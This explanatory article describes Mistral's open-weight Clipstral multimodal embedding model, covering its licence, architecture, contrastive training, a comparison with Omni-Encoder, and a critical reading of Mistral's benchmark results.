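# Clipstral, Mistral's open embedding model for images, video and text

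## What Mistral released and what an embedding model does

Clipstral is a neural network that turns images, short video clips and text in many languages into lists of numbers, so that a computer can measure how similar any two of them are. Each list is called an embedding, or vector. People can use such models to search a photo archive with a sentence, sort pictures into categories or remove duplicates. Mistral, a French AI company, released Clipstral on 30 November 2026 under the official name Mistral Multimodal Embed. It has 1.24 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and in Mistral's own tests no open model with up to 4 billion parameters was better at finding images and videos.

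### What is public

Mistral published the model's weights (its trained parameters), a technical report, and the inference code, which runs the model on new inputs. The weights are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The download is about 2.5 gigabytes, according to *Bild- und Videosuche selbst hosten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German trade site KIberblick.

The licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model, commercially or otherwise. Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the licence text and existing notices, and mark any files they changed. These conditions barely affect a firm that only runs the model in-house. Mistral's *Model weights*, an older list of the company's downloadable models, slightly overstates the licence's freedom by saying it permits use "without any constraints". Mistral doesn't release all its models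 under Apache 2.0. The same list has Codestral, a model that writes code, under a non-production licence, and Pixtral Large, which reads images, under a research licence.

Mistral does not list training data or training code among the things it released. Outsiders can run and adapt Clipstral, but they cannot rebuild it or directly check whether its training set included photographs from a public benchmark, so "open-weight" is a better label than "open source". Mistral has released models this way before. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their makers disclose, found no information on the pretraining data of Mistral Large 3, a much bigger general-purpose model that also has an Apache licence.

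### Mistral's earlier embedding models

Mistral has sold embeddings since 11 December 2023, when it opened its developer platform with three chat models and one embedding model, Mistral Embed. According to Mistral's *La Plateforme* (2023), Mistral Embed takes only text, returns 1,024 numbers per passage and costs $0.10 per million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. On 28 May 2025, Mistral released a second embedding model, for program code, at $0.15 per million tokens (Mistral, *Codestral Embed*, 2025).

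Customers reach both through an API, meaning they send their text to Mistral's servers and get vectors back. Mistral also offers to install Codestral Embed on a customer's own machines, by arrangement. When Codestral Embed came out, the software developer Simon Willison objected to relying on an API alone. He wrote that he was happy to pay for one, but only if the weights were open too. His reasoning applies to anyone who plans to store millions of vectors. Each training run produces its own coordinate system, so Mistral Embed's vectors can't be compared with Clipstral's, even though both contain 1,024 numbers. Every new document and query therefore has to go through the same model that processed the old ones. If that model is available only through an API and the API closes, the stored vectors become nearly useless, whereas someone with a copy of the weights can keep running the model.

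Cornelißen calls Clipstral Mistral's first open embedding model. This looks right, though the evidence is mostly the lack of an earlier one in the catalogues. *Model weights*, whose newest entries date from July 2025, lists chat, code, audio and image-reading models but no embedding models. Mistral's *Models Overview*, a later catalogue, describes the embedding category as models for text or code, which fits only the two API products.

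Cornelißen reports that Mistral currently has no API for Clipstral, so anyone who wants to use the model has to run it themselves.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, a video or a text. Clipstral's embeddings always have 1,024 numbers, whether the input is one word, a long paragraph or a video. These numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a map. Training adjusts the network until items with similar content lie close together, without anyone deciding beforehand what each coordinate should mean.

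The model places images, video clips and texts in the same coordinate system, called a shared embedding space, so a sentence can lie near a photo it describes.

To say how near, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways. For vectors *a* and *b*:

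cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which comes from multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Vectors of three numbers are enough to show how this works. Suppose a model produced the following vectors for a photo of a dog on a beach and two captions (the values are invented).

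| Item | Vector | Length | Dot product with photo | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog on a beach | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | – | – |
| "A dog running on the sand" | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| "Quarterly sales by region" | (6, 2, −3) | 7 | 8 | 8 / (3 × 7) = 0.38 |

For the matching dog caption, the dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. For the unrelated sales caption, it is 2×6 + 1×2 + 2×(−3), which is also 8. The two are equal because the sales caption has a longer vector, which inflates its dot product. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of its two vectors removes that effect and gives the cosine of the angle between them. The angle is about 27 degrees for the dog caption and 68 degrees for the sales caption. Many systems scale every vector to length 1 in advance, so that the dot product equals the cosine similarity.

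### What real scores look like

Real scores are less tidy. Hugging Face's *Multimodal Embedding & Reranker Models with Sentence Transformers*, a tutorial for a widely used Python library, includes a worked example with two photos and four captions. The example uses Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, an open embedding model from Alibaba that also handles images, video and text.

| Caption | Photo of a green car | Photo of a bee |
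|---|---|---|
| "A green car parked in front of a yellow building" | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| "A red car driving on a highway" | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| "A bee on a pink flower" | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| "A wasp on a wooden table" | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The correct captions score clearly higher than the others, but still only 0.51 and 0.67. Hugging Face attributes these low scores to the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to cluster in separate regions of the space. Because of this gap, a text and an image rarely come very close even when they match. The order of the results, which is what matters for search, stays the same.

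A fixed cut-off such as "above 0.5 is a match" does not carry over from one model to another, and Clipstral will have its own range of scores. When Hugging Face ran a similar test on an older model, CLIP, the correct pairs scored between 0.22 and 0.24 and the wrong ones 0.12 or less. A score of 0.22 is a clear match there, while Qwen3-VL-Embedding gave 0.27 to a mismatched pair, a wasp caption and a photo of a bee. Two texts also usually score higher with each other than a text does with an image, so if photos and texts are ranked in one list, a typed query may well return the texts first and place a better photo below them.

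### Search, classification and duplicates as one operation

According to Mistral, search, classification and deduplication all reduce to a nearest-neighbour lookup, which finds the stored vectors closest to a given vector. The table of car and bee scores shows why.

Each row is a search in which the caption is the query and the photos are the collection. The photo with the highest score comes first. In a real system, the operator computes the vectors of the whole collection once and stores them. When a query arrives, the model processes only the query, and the system compares its vector with the stored ones. For a million photos with 1,024 numbers each, the comparison takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary server can do in under a second. The query can also be a photo or a clip, since those have vectors in the same space.

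You can classify a photo by reading down its column. The photo is now the query, and the captions are the classes. The car photo scores highest with the green-car caption, so that caption becomes its label. This is zero-shot classification, which sorts items into classes described only in words, without labelled training examples. To add a class, you write another description.

Duplicate detection compares images with images. An exact copy of a photo gets the same vector and a similarity of 1, and a resized or lightly cropped copy should get a nearby vector. The operator looks up each photo's nearest neighbours and flags those whose similarity is above a threshold, which has to be chosen by testing on that collection.

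A lookup always returns the nearest item, even when nothing matches. Neither photo in the table shows a red car on a highway, but a search for one still returns the green car, with a score of 0.20. Likewise, a classifier with four classes will put a picture of a sandwich into one of them, even if none of them fits.

Clipstral outputs only vectors, so it cannot caption a photo, count the people in it or explain why two clips scored as similar. On Hugging Face, Mistral lists it under "feature extraction", the site's category for models that output numbers for other programs to use. A product that answers questions about a video archive could use Clipstral to find the relevant clips, but it would need a second, generative model to analyze them and write the answer.

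### Dual encoders

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into an embedding. Clipstral is a dual encoder, meaning that it has separate encoders for visual input and for text, which Mistral trained to produce comparable embeddings. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for one of its own retrieval models uses a similar term, "bi-encoder", to mean that the model encodes the query and the document independently.

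That independence makes it possible to compute the collection's vectors in advance. The alternative is a cross-encoder, or reranker, which takes a query and an item together and outputs one score for the pair. Hugging Face notes that rerankers tend to give better results but are slower, because they process each pair individually. Searching a million photos with a reranker would take a million runs of the network per query, while a dual encoder would need only one. A common compromise is to use an embedding model to pick a shortlist of about ten items and a reranker to order them.

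The approach goes back to 2021. *Nomic Embed Vision* (2024), a report on another open image embedding model, names OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN as the starting point. Both teams trained on huge numbers of images and their accompanying text from the web, using a method that pulls matching pairs together in the embedding space and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The resulting models did well at retrieval and classification tasks they weren't specifically trained for, sometimes better than systems trained on labelled examples. The nickname Clipstral presumably combines CLIP and Mistral.

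### R@1 and top-1 accuracy

Nearly every benchmark figure for Clipstral and its rivals is one of two percentages.

Recall at 1, or R@1, is the share of queries for which the first result is the right one. If a tester runs 1,000 captions against a set of photos and the correct photo ranks first 800 times, R@1 is 80%. Mistral measures R@1 from text to image or video and from image or video to text, then averages the two. A correct photo in second place counts as a miss, even if the photo ranked first fits the caption equally well. R@1 also depends on the size of the pool. Ranking first among 1,000 photos is much easier than ranking first among a million, so R@1 on a benchmark doesn't predict R@1 on a large archive.

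Top-1 accuracy is the share of items whose highest-scoring class is correct. Hugging Face lists three older CLIP models with zero-shot scores of 63.3%, 68.1% and 75.4% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs. Random guessing would get 0.1% on ImageNet but 50% on a task with two classes, so how good a score of 75% is depends on the number of classes.

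## How Clipstral turns images, video and text into vectors

Clipstral consists of three neural networks. Mistral lists a vision transformer with 409 million parameters, a spatio-temporal encoder for video with 50 million, and a text encoder with 783 million. The spatio-temporal encoder relates both positions within a frame and moments in time.

| Part | Parameters | Share of the model | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
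| Vision transformer | 409 million | 33% | Images and, presumably, single video frames |
| Spatio-temporal encoder | 50 million | 4% | Video |
| Text encoder | 783 million | 63% | Text |

The sizes add up to 1.242 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that makes 2.48 gigabytes, which matches the download size, so Mistral evidently stores each parameter in 16 bits. The text encoder accounts for about 1.6 gigabytes.

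Computing the vectors of a photo archive requires only the vision transformer, and embedding a typed query requires only the text encoder. In principle, an operator could keep just the text encoder on the machine that answers queries and do the compute-heavy image processing elsewhere.

Clipstral uses most of its parameters to process text, as do some other image models. For example, Mistral puts the So400m version of SigLIP 2, Google's image and text model, at 1.14 billion parameters in total, but the vision transformer that "400m" refers to has only about 400 million.

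### Patches

A vision transformer first cuts an image into small squares, called patches, much as a text model cuts a sentence into tokens. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels are common. Omni-Encoder, an Alibaba model that handles images, video and audio, uses them (Sun, Wang and colleagues, *When Does Sharing Work?*, 2026). Clipstral's patches may be a different size, but the number of patches is calculated the same way.

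A photo of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network multiplies these 588 numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector for the patch. It also encodes the patch's row and column, because otherwise the later steps could not distinguish a photo from a version with its patches shuffled.

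### Attention and pooling

At this stage each vector describes only its own 14 by 14 pixels. A patch of brown fur could belong to a dog, a bear or a rug. The attention step passes information between patches.

For every patch, the network computes three new vectors: the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of one patch's query with every patch's key, which gives a score for each patch, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Then it averages the values using those weights. Suppose an image had only three patches, with values (4, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average would be (2.2, 0.8), and the network would add this to the patch's existing vector.

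Training sets the matrices that produce the queries and keys, which determines which patches influence each other. After each round of attention, a small network processes every patch separately. These two steps repeat over many layers, until the vector of the fur patch also reflects the snout and the leash elsewhere in the photo.

The small photo still has 256 vectors after the last layer, and pooling combines them into the single vector a search system needs. The simplest method is to average them. Omni-Encoder, by Sun and colleagues, uses attention pooling, in which a learned query scores all the patches so that the dog can count for more than the sand around it. Both methods work with any number of patches, so either would suit a model that accepts images of any size. One more matrix multiplication can then resize the pooled vector to the designers' chosen length, which is 1,024 for Clipstral.

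### Native resolution and its cost

Many older encoders accept only square images of a fixed size, so software has to resize every photo first. Fitting a photo of 1,400 by 700 pixels into a 224 by 224 square shrinks the width by a factor of 6.25 and the height by about 3.1. A ball 50 pixels across becomes an ellipse 8 pixels wide and 16 high, which covers about half a patch. Cropping the photo to a square first would preserve the ball's shape but discard half the picture.

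Clipstral processes images and clips at native resolution, keeping their original size and proportions. With 14-pixel patches, the wide photo becomes a 100-by-50 grid of 5,000 patches, and the ball takes up about the area of ten patches.

An encoder can accept a large image and still produce a poor vector for it. Mistral notes that some open encoders lose accuracy at high resolution. One reason may be that a network trained only on 16-by-16 grids of patches has never processed a patch in row 40.

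The price of native resolution is computing time, because attention compares every patch with every other.

| Image size in pixels | Patches | Patch pairs per attention step |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 1,400 × 700 | 5,000 | 25 million |
| 4,000 × 3,000 | 60,990 | 3.7 billion |

From the first row to the second, the number of patches grows 20-fold and the number of pairs 381-fold. The total work grows by a factor between those two, because the network also does a lot of arithmetic on each patch separately. For a vision transformer of about 400 million parameters, the factor is 30 by a rough count.

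The last row is a 12-megapixel phone photo, and few operators will want to process 61,000 patches per picture. They can shrink photos beforehand while keeping the proportions. At 1,000 by 750 pixels, the phone photo has 3,763 patches, a sixteenth as many. How much they can shrink photos depends on the size of the smallest objects people will search for. Mistral tested models at several resolutions for its benchmarks and reported the best result for each model, so full size is not necessarily the best setting.

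### How 16 frames become one vector

A video is a series of still images, or frames, typically 25 or 30 per second. Clipstral uses 16 frames per clip, according to oaoage's *Mistral Multimodal Embed* (2026), a Japanese summary of Mistral's announcement. Clipstral doesn't take sound as input, so a search for something a speaker mentions in a video will fail unless the frames also show it.

Fifty million parameters would be very few for the spatio-temporal encoder to interpret video from raw pixels. More likely, the vision transformer processes each frame as if it were a photo, and the spatio-temporal encoder then combines the results into a single vector. Sun and colleagues describe this approach, adding a lightweight module for time to a trained image encoder, as one of two established ways to make a video encoder. The other is to build an encoder for video from the start.

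Averaging the 16 frame vectors would be the simplest way to combine them, but an average ignores order. A clip of a door opening and the same clip played backwards contain the same frames, so they would get the same vector, and a search for "a person closes a door" would score them equally. A network that processes the frames together with their positions in time can give the two clips different vectors. Whether Clipstral's network does so reliably needs testing, because many video benchmarks contain clips that can be identified from a single frame.

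Sixteen frames cover a short clip much better than a long one. If the frames are evenly spaced, they are about half a second apart in an eight-second clip and four seconds apart in a one-minute clip. A fall or a goal that lasts two seconds can happen entirely between two frames of the longer clip. Cornelißen, citing Mistral's model card, reports that the training videos lasted up to about a minute and that users have to split longer recordings into sections.

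Native resolution also takes more computation for video. A frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 4,641 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so 16 frames have 74,256. Comparing all of these with one another would involve 5.5 billion pairs at each attention step. Comparing only patches in the same frame would involve 345 million, a sixteenth as many. This is a good reason to process the frames one at a time and use a small second network to link them.

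### Text of any length, in many languages

Text goes through similar stages. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a learned vector for each piece. The text encoder applies attention to these vectors and produces 1,024 numbers.

Clipstral's vocabulary has about 131,000 entries. A small vocabulary built for English splits a German compound or a Hindi word into many fragments, sometimes single characters, so the network has to process a longer sequence of less informative pieces. A large multilingual vocabulary has room for longer pieces from many languages, but it uses more parameters because every entry needs its own vector. With 1,024 numbers per entry, for example, 131,000 entries would use 134 million parameters before the first layer of attention.

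According to Mistral, most open encoders support only English and stop at 32 to 77 tokens. That is roughly 24 to 58 English words. Clipstral has no such cut-off. With the other encoders, the software usually drops the rest of the text without a warning, so if a shop's description of a sofa mentions the colour in its fifth sentence, the colour has no influence on the vector.

This matters less for ordinary search, since hardly anyone types a 58-word query. It matters more when the collection contains long texts, or when someone wants to check whether paragraph-length captions fit their images.

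The 2024 image and text model jina-clip-v2 went past the cap before Clipstral did. Elastic, a search software company, lists it with a maximum of 8,192 tokens and support for 89 languages. It also returns 1,024 numbers. But its images can have at most 512 by 512 pixels, and it has no video encoder. It isn't among the 14 models in Mistral's comparison.

A longer text still becomes a vector of only 1,024 numbers. An article about ten topics gets one vector that blends all ten, so it may match a query about one of them worse than a single paragraph on that topic would. Splitting long texts by topic therefore still makes sense, even when no length limit requires it.

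Older CLIP models are also often worse at comparing texts with each other than models made for text alone, so many search systems have to run one model for documents and another for pictures (Koukounas, Mastrapas and colleagues, 2024, *jina-clip-v2*). Clipstral's large text encoder might narrow the gap, but Mistral's 37 benchmarks can't be used to check this, because they all involve images or video.

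### One input per vector

Clipstral encodes images and text separately, so attention can't link a word to an image patch. If a customer uploads a photo of a chair and adds "the same, but in red", Clipstral therefore can't process the two as one query, Cornelißen notes. The workaround is to compute a vector for each and average them. The average lies between the chair and the general idea of redness, and may well be near some red chairs, but the calculation doesn't apply "but in red" as an instruction to change the colour of this particular chair. A vision-language model embedder such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding suits such queries better because it processes images and text together.

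### How contrastive training aligns the encoders

Before training, two separate encoders don't produce comparable vectors. The vector of a dog photo is no closer to the vector of "a dog" than to that of "a tax form". Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP and ALIGN, makes the vectors comparable.

In each training step, the computer takes a batch of, say, 1,000 images with their captions and calculates the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives a 1,000 by 1,000 table of scores. The 1,000 scores on the diagonal belong to the true pairs, and the computer treats the other 999,000 as mismatches. A formula called the loss turns the table into one number that measures how wrong the scores are, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters of both encoders to reduce that number.

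The mismatched pairs need no extra labeling, but some of them actually match. If a batch contains two photos of dogs on beaches, the caption of one probably fits the other too, yet training still pushes that caption's vector away from the other photo's.

**Softmax.** CLIP's loss treats each row of the table as a multiple-choice question about which caption belongs to the image. The softmax function converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. For three captions with similarities *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, of which the first is correct:

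probability of the right caption = exp(*s*₁/*τ*) / (exp(*s*₁/*τ*) + exp(*s*₂/*τ*) + exp(*s*₃/*τ*))

Here *τ* is the temperature, which controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 with the right caption and 0.3 and 0.1 with two others, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 8, 3 and 1, and the exponentials are 2,981, 20.1 and 2.7. The right caption gets a probability of 2,981 / 3,003.8, or about 0.99. The loss for this row is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.008, which is close to the minimum of zero.

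At a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give a probability of 0.48. At a temperature of 0.1, if the closest wrong caption scored 0.75 instead of 0.3, the probability would fall to 0.62 and the loss would rise to 0.47. Training therefore concentrates on wrong captions that score close to the right one. CLIP also computes the loss down the columns, matching each caption to its image, and averages the two directions.

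Softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding 0.1 to every similarity in the table would not change the loss. This helps to explain why a correct pair can score as low as 0.22 in CLIP. At a temperature of 0.01, a caption that scores 0.23 gets about 60,000 times the probability of one that scores 0.12, so raising the correct pair's score further would barely reduce the loss.

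**Sigmoid.** SigLIP, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, replaces the multiple-choice question with a yes-or-no question for every cell of the table. Sun and colleagues use the same loss for Omni-Encoder and give it as:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(*y*ᵢⱼ (*s* · cosᵢⱼ + *b*))

*N* is the number of pairs in the batch, and cosᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image *i* and text *j*. The label *y*ᵢⱼ is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch. The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training learns the scale *s* and the bias *b* along with everything else. With an invented scale of 10 and a bias of −5, the three captions from the softmax example come out like this:

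| Caption | Cosine similarity | 10 × similarity − 5 | Probability of a match | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because each pair's probability is calculated separately. The overall level of the similarity scores now matters too, so raising every score by 0.1 would increase the penalty for the wrong captions.

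The sigmoid loss became popular mainly because it scales well. Softmax needs the sum over a whole row before it can give a probability for any caption in it, which is awkward when a batch is spread over many processors. The sigmoid loss can handle each cell independently. Sun and colleagues also use this property because they process images, video and audio in separate passes that don't share a sum.

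### What is known about Clipstral's training

On Hugging Face, Mistral tags Clipstral as "contrastive" and gives its model type as "mistral_contrastive". Either loss would fit that label. The nickname resembles CLIP's name and the model's size resembles SigLIP's, but these similarities don't establish that Mistral copied either model's recipe.

The choice of loss makes no practical difference to someone who only computes vectors, but it matters for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on one's own data. A company that fine-tunes with a different loss, or a very different temperature, can shift the whole range of scores and make its old thresholds useless. Mistral's technical report, *Clipstral: Image, Video, and Multilingual Text Embedder*, is worth consulting before fine-tuning, and also for the training data, the order of the training stages and any ablations, which are experiments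 that remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes. The parameter counts alone can't show, for example, whether good video results come from the 50-million-parameter encoder or just from a lot of training video.

### Sharing one encoder across images, video and audio

Clipstral has an extra network for video. In Omni-Encoder, Sun and colleagues tried to do without one. Their vision transformer uses the same parameters for images, video, audio and video with sound, and only text has its own encoder. The shared network is the So400m version of SigLIP 2, so it is about as large as Clipstral's vision transformer.

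The inputs differ in how they enter the network. For video, the first step combines patches from two neighbouring frames, and for a photo it uses the same image twice. Sound enters as a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and a small separate component cuts this chart into slices of time.

The position of each patch then includes a time as well as a row and a column. Sun and colleagues give this time in seconds instead of numbering the frames. If a system takes 16 frames from every clip, frame 8 comes about two seconds into a five-second clip but almost half a minute into a one-minute clip, so the frame number alone doesn't show how much time has passed. Times in seconds let the network distinguish a quick movement from a slow one. Sun and colleagues also say that their model works on videos several times longer than the 5 to 30 seconds typical of its training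 clips.

When different kinds of data share parameters, one kind can dominate the adjustments during training and make the network worse at the rest. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues run a batch of each kind in turn, with images, video, audio and video with sound in a ratio of 64:16:64:16. They add up the adjustments from each round and change the parameters once at the end of it. The training set had about 170 million image-text pairs, 42 million each for video and audio, and 30 million videos with sound.

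The table compares the finished model with SigLIP-SO400M, the image model that Sun and colleagues treat as its starting point. The ImageNet figures are top-1 accuracy and the others are R@1, all in percent.

| Test | SigLIP-SO400M | Omni-Encoder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ordinary photos) | 84.1 | 83.1 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photos) | 78.7 | 77.0 | −1.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 75.5 | 72.0 | −3.5 |
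| ImageNet-A (photos chosen because they fooled a classifier) | 79.3 | 84.1 | +4.8 |
| COCO, finding the photo for a caption | 55.8 | 54.7 | −1.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption for a photo | 71.7 | 74.3 | +2.6 |
| MSR-VTT (video) | 41.3 | 54.2 | +12.9 |
| ActivityNet (video) | 34.5 | 53.5 | +19.0 |
| VATEX (video) | 50.9 | 55.1 | +4.2 |

On still images, the model did slightly worse in four tests and better in two, so the sharing did little harm there. The largest drop was on drawings. The model improved a lot on video, but the starting model was made for still images, and training on 42 million videos would probably have helped any encoder. In audio search, Omni-Encoder scored 42.2% on the AudioCaps test, just ahead of the best specialist model's 41.7%, but Sun and colleagues applied an extra calibration to the scores that they used for no other task.

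Sun and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that joint training improves performance on each kind of input compared with separate training. Testing this would require separate encoders of the same size trained on the same data, and the results table includes none. It compares Omni-Encoder with its starting point and with other teams' models, which differ in data, size and method at once. On some tests, such as ActivityNet, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B is still well ahead, with 63.3% against Omni-Encoder's 53.5%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of Qwen's model and not to interference between the kinds of data, but they didn't train a larger Omni-Encoder to check.

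The study shows that an encoder of about 400 million parameters can take on video and sound and remain good at photos. Clipstral's additional 50 million parameters for video are therefore a design choice rather than a technical necessity. They make up only 4% of the model, and an operator who indexes only photos doesn't need to run them. Omni-Encoder has no such part to leave out, so even a system that handles only one kind of input has to include the full shared network. Sun and colleagues list this as a limitation.

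## What Mistral's benchmarks show

Mistral compared Clipstral with 14 other open-weight models on 37 benchmarks. Among the models with up to 4 billion parameters, Clipstral came first in image and video retrieval and second in image and video classification. Two days after the release, Cornelißen wrote that no independent measurements existed yet.

### How Mistral ran the comparison

The 14 rivals belong to eight families, six of which appear in two sizes. Meta made PE-Core (Perception Encoder) and MetaCLIP 2. Google made SigLIP 2, TIPSv2, VideoPrism and EmbeddingGemma 2. NVIDIA made C-RADIOv4, and Alibaba made Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The smallest model has 0.44 billion parameters and the largest has 8.14 billion.

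The benchmarks fall into four groups: image retrieval, image classification, video retrieval and video classification. Mistral averages the scores within each group, using R@1 for retrieval and top-1 accuracy for classification.

An average lead doesn't show how much two models differ on each benchmark. If one model led another by an average of 2.7 points across ten benchmarks, it might lead by about that much on all of them, or it might lead by 27 points on one and tie on the other nine. In the second case, an operator whose photos resemble those in the other nine would gain nothing by switching to the leading model.

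The retrieval scores also average two search directions, which probably overstates how well typed search works. On the COCO photo benchmark, for example, each photo has about five captions, so a search for captions has about five correct answers and a search for photos has only one. Omni-Encoder scores 74.3% on COCO when searching for captions and 54.7% when searching for photos with a typed query. The average, 64.5%, is almost ten points above the typed-search score.

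### Each model at its best setting

Mistral evaluated each model at its best input resolution and transform. A transform fits a picture to the model's input, for example by squeezing it into a square or cropping it.

Every model uses its best setting because any single size would handicap some of them. This prevents Mistral from winning just by picking a bad size for its rivals.

The scores are probably a little higher than an operator will get, because they come from the best setting, which can only be identified from the test results. An operator has to pick a setting before knowing the right answers. Models with more settings to try also get more chances at a lucky high score. Clipstral accepts images of any size, so it may have had more chances than an encoder with one fixed input size.

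It also matters whether Mistral picked one setting per model or a new one for every benchmark. Here is an invented model with two benchmarks and two image sizes:

| Image size | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 448 pixels | 74% | 70% | 72% |
| Best size for each benchmark | 80% | 70% | 75% |

The model's best mean is 72% when both benchmarks use the same size. Choosing the best size for each benchmark separately raises the mean to 75%, which the model can't reach at any single size. The three-point difference is larger than Clipstral's lead in image retrieval. Mistral's captions don't make clear which method it used. The bar charts are captioned "each model at its best tested resolution and transform", while the plots of accuracy against size seem to apply "best" to each benchmark separately. If Mistral treated all models alike, much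 of the inflation cancels out in the ranking, but the absolute scores are still too high.

The number of frames also matters for video. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, tested their models with up to 64 frames per video, four times as many as Clipstral uses. If Mistral gave every model 16 frames, Qwen's models had a lower frame limit than in those tests. If it gave Qwen's models 64, they received more frames than Clipstral did. Either choice is defensible, but anyone relying on a two-point lead in video would need to know which one Mistral made.

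### The scores

The table lists the models with up to 4 billion parameters that made the top five in at least one group. A dash means the model wasn't in the top five for that group. Where there are two figures, Mistral ran the model with two kinds of instructions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Image retrieval | Image classification | Video retrieval | Video classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
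| Clipstral | 1.24 | 80.2% | 79.2% | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 2.13 | 77.5% / 74.4% | – | 61.9% / 61.2% | 57.8% / 54.7% |
| PE-Core-G | 2.42 | – | 81.6% | 60.9% | 55.1% |
| PE-Core-L | 0.67 | – | 78.8% | – | 52.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 0.44 | 75.8% / 73.8% | – | 61.0% / 59.4% | – |
| MetaCLIP 2-bigG | 3.63 | 75.5% | 79.1% | – | – |
| C-RADIOv4-H | 1.37 | 75.6% | – | – | – |
| SigLIP2-g | 1.87 | – | 78.4% | – | – |
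| VideoPrism-LvT-L | 0.58 | – | – | 58.5% | 51.5% |

In image retrieval, Clipstral ranks the right item first in about 802 of 1,000 searches, compared with 775 at best for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which means 12% fewer misses. In video retrieval, it leads by 21 searches in 1,000, or 5.5% fewer misses. Someone typing a few queries a day would hardly notice either difference, but both could matter more to a system that runs millions of searches and uses only the first result.

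All the models do much worse on video than on still images. Clipstral gets more than a third of the video searches wrong and misclassifies 43% of the clips. This may be partly because many clips in a benchmark look alike, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much harder video is in general.

### Two scores for the Qwen model

Qwen3-VL-Embedding takes a written instruction with each input. Li and colleagues give the default as "Represent the user's input", but an operator can replace it with one like "Identify the action in this video". The model processes the instruction before the photo or clip, so the same clip gets a different vector when the instruction changes.

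Mistral reports results for both general-purpose and task-tuned instructions. The higher score in each pair presumably comes from the task-tuned instructions. Li and colleagues trained the model on datasets that each had an instruction defining what counts as relevant, so it should do better when the instruction fits the task. Because this is an inference, the table labels the scores only as higher and lower.

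In video classification, the wording of the instruction given to Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B determines whether it scores above or below Clipstral. Its higher score is 0.8 points above Clipstral's, while its lower score is 2.3 points below and also puts it behind PE-Core-G. Mistral's summary uses the higher score and counts the Qwen model as ahead.

That seems fair to Qwen. Someone who wants to sort clips by action knows the task and can write a suitable instruction in a minute. Dual encoders get similar help in many classification tests. *MIEB* (2025), a large public benchmark for image embeddings, uses class descriptions such as "A photo of a Circus cyaneus, a type of bird", which give the text encoder more information than the Latin name alone.

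If Mistral tried several instructions on the test data and kept the best, the higher figure is inflated in the same way as the best-resolution scores. If the instruction accompanies the stored clips, one set of vectors may not serve both search and classification equally well. An operator would then have to compute vectors for the collection twice or accept a general-purpose instruction. Clipstral's single set of vectors produced all four of its scores, apart from any differences in resolution.

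Clipstral leads the Qwen model in retrieval with either choice, by 2.7 or 5.8 points on images and by 2.1 or 2.8 on video.

### Does the headline claim hold?

Mistral claims that Clipstral has the strongest image and video retrieval of any open-weight multimodal model with up to 4 billion parameters, and this is true of the models Mistral tested.

The limit of 4 billion parameters excludes only one of the 14 rivals, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which is 6.6 times the size of Clipstral. Mistral acknowledges that this model is better at retrieval and video classification. When it is included, Clipstral ranks second in image retrieval, video retrieval and image classification, and third in video classification.

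Results on MMEB-V2, a public collection of 78 datasets that Li and colleagues used, allow a rough estimate of the larger Qwen model's lead over Clipstral. Qwen's 8B model beat its 2B model on that collection by 5.4 points in image retrieval and 4.8 in video retrieval. If the gaps were the same in Mistral's tests, the 8B model would score about 83% and 67%, roughly three points more than Clipstral in each. Many operators won't find that gain worth running a model more than six times Clipstral's size.

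In the summary at the top of its announcement, Mistral goes further than the headline claim and describes Clipstral as "outperforming larger models" in classification as well as retrieval. This is true of some larger models. In image classification, Clipstral beats MetaCLIP 2-bigG, which is almost three times its size, by only 0.1 points, and it trails PE-Core-G, which is about twice its size, by 2.4 points.

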